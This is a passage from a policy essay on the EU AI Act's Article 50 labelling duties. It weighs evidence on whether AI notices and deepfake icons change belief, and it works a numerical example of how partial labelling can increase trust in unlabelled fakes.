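Whether the text needs a label depends on where it is used. A lawyer who copies it into a brief is addressing a judge, not informing the public, so the labelling duty probably doesn't apply. A website that publishes it automatically as advice on housing law probably does need a label. If an editor reviews it first and the site takes responsibility, no label is needed. This exception is the closest Article 50 comes to requiring accuracy, because an editor who examined the substance properly would look up the case. But an editor who missed the error could still publish the invented case without a label, because the exception depends on whether the review took place, not on whether it caught the error.

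Bontcheva and colleagues state that labels aren't meant to tell people whether content is trustworthy. The law's aims include reducing impersonation, fraud and manipulation, and victims of these often most need to know where a message came from.

### Whether knowing that it is AI makes people careful

The European Commission says the duty to identify chatbots is meant to help people make informed decisions, avoid relying on the system too much and adjust their trust. This assumes that people who know they are dealing with AI will be suitably cautious.

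Experiments on wrong AI answers give reason to doubt that labels keep people from believing them. Shaw and Nave's participants and the radiologists who read mammograms all believed that their advice came from AI, which is the information Article 50 guarantees, but wrong advice still misled many of them.

But these experiments had no group that received the same advice without knowing its source. People might have relied on the advice even more if they hadn't known where it came from. The experiments therefore show that a notice isn't sufficient, but they don't show that it has no effect.

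Learning that something is AI is also different from learning that it may be wrong. The disclaimer that seemed to help in the LSAT experiment reminded people to verify the answer, whereas Article 50 requires only a notice that AI is involved. A chatbot can comply by opening with "I'm an AI assistant", which most of its users already know.

Like disclaimers, these notices can lose their effect with repetition. The Commission calls this "banner blindness" and therefore wants reminders to be proportionate.

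### Why a label should do more for a video than for a text

People treat a video as evidence because they assume that a camera recorded something that happened. If they learn that it is an AI-generated deepfake, they no longer have that reason to believe it. A written claim about pensions doesn't record an event in this way, and it is right or wrong whoever wrote it, so a reader who learns that AI wrote it still has to check.

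The best argument for the European label is that viewers increasingly can't recognize AI content for themselves, and the label identifies it before they have formed an opinion. It also puts little burden on honest publishers. Even if most viewers ignore the icon, fact-checkers, journalists and platforms can act on the underlying mark.

The label only works if people notice and understand it, and the evidence that they do is encouraging. The Commission's AI Office tested several icon designs on people in several member states. According to Bontcheva and colleagues, all the designs were highly noticeable, but those with a word such as "modified" were significantly clearer and more noticeable than those without. The final icons therefore include such words.

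The test also covered how authentic and trustworthy the content seemed, but the Code gives no results for either, and no sample size. According to the Code, the full study will be made public. The published findings therefore support the icon's design more than the theory that labels change belief. A person can notice and understand the label on a deepfake of a politician and still come away with a worse opinion of the politician, because the voice and face are easier to remember than two letters in a corner. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to ask people afterwards what they think of the politician, as well as whether they saw the icon.

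Labels can also lower belief in true content. An accurate public health video with an AI presenter may need the same "GENERATED" icon as a fraud. If viewers read the icon as a warning, they will discount both. The "MODIFIED" icon is similarly ambiguous, because it could refer to a new background or a new face. The Code encourages publishers to explain what they changed but doesn't require it.

### What happens to the fakes without a label

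Once some fakes carry labels, viewers may start to assume that everything else is real. They do have reason to trust unlabelled videos slightly more than before. If 200 of 1,000 videos are deepfakes and a third of the deepfakes are labelled, about 133 remain among 933 unlabelled videos, and the chance that an unlabelled video is fake falls from 20% to about 14%. But viewers who trust unlabelled videos more will also trust the remaining fakes more.

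Whether labels reduce deception overall then depends on how many fakes they reach. In an invented example, half of viewers believe a typical deepfake when there are no labels anywhere. After labelling begins, 30% believe a deepfake with a label, and 55% believe one without. If s is the share of deepfakes with a label, the average share of viewers who are fooled is:

30s + 55(1 − s) = 55 − 25s

This is below the original 50% only if s is above 20%. In a March 2026 audit, Indicator found that Instagram labelled 14% of AI posts and LinkedIn 67%. At 14%, the labels in this example would slightly raise the share of viewers fooled, to 51.5%, while at 67% they would lower it to about 38%.

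The threshold depends on the invented rates of belief. If people drew no conclusion from a missing label, any amount of labelling would help. If labels barely changed belief, even nearly complete coverage might not make up for the extra trust in unlabelled fakes. A useful experiment therefore has to measure belief in both labelled and unlabelled items, and compare both with a group that sees no labels.

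Averages also hide which fakes are unlabelled. Advertisers and broadcasters are likely to label their content because they risk fines and damage to their reputations. A fraudster who has cloned a politician's voice won't label the recording, and can choose a tool that adds no watermark. The duty will probably work best on content whose makers never meant to deceive, so the most harmful fakes will be over-represented among the unlabelled ones. Enforcement against the companies that supply the tools can reduce this problem, since a watermark added by default will catch careless deceivers, but it can't eliminate the problem while people can run models that add no watermark on their own computers.
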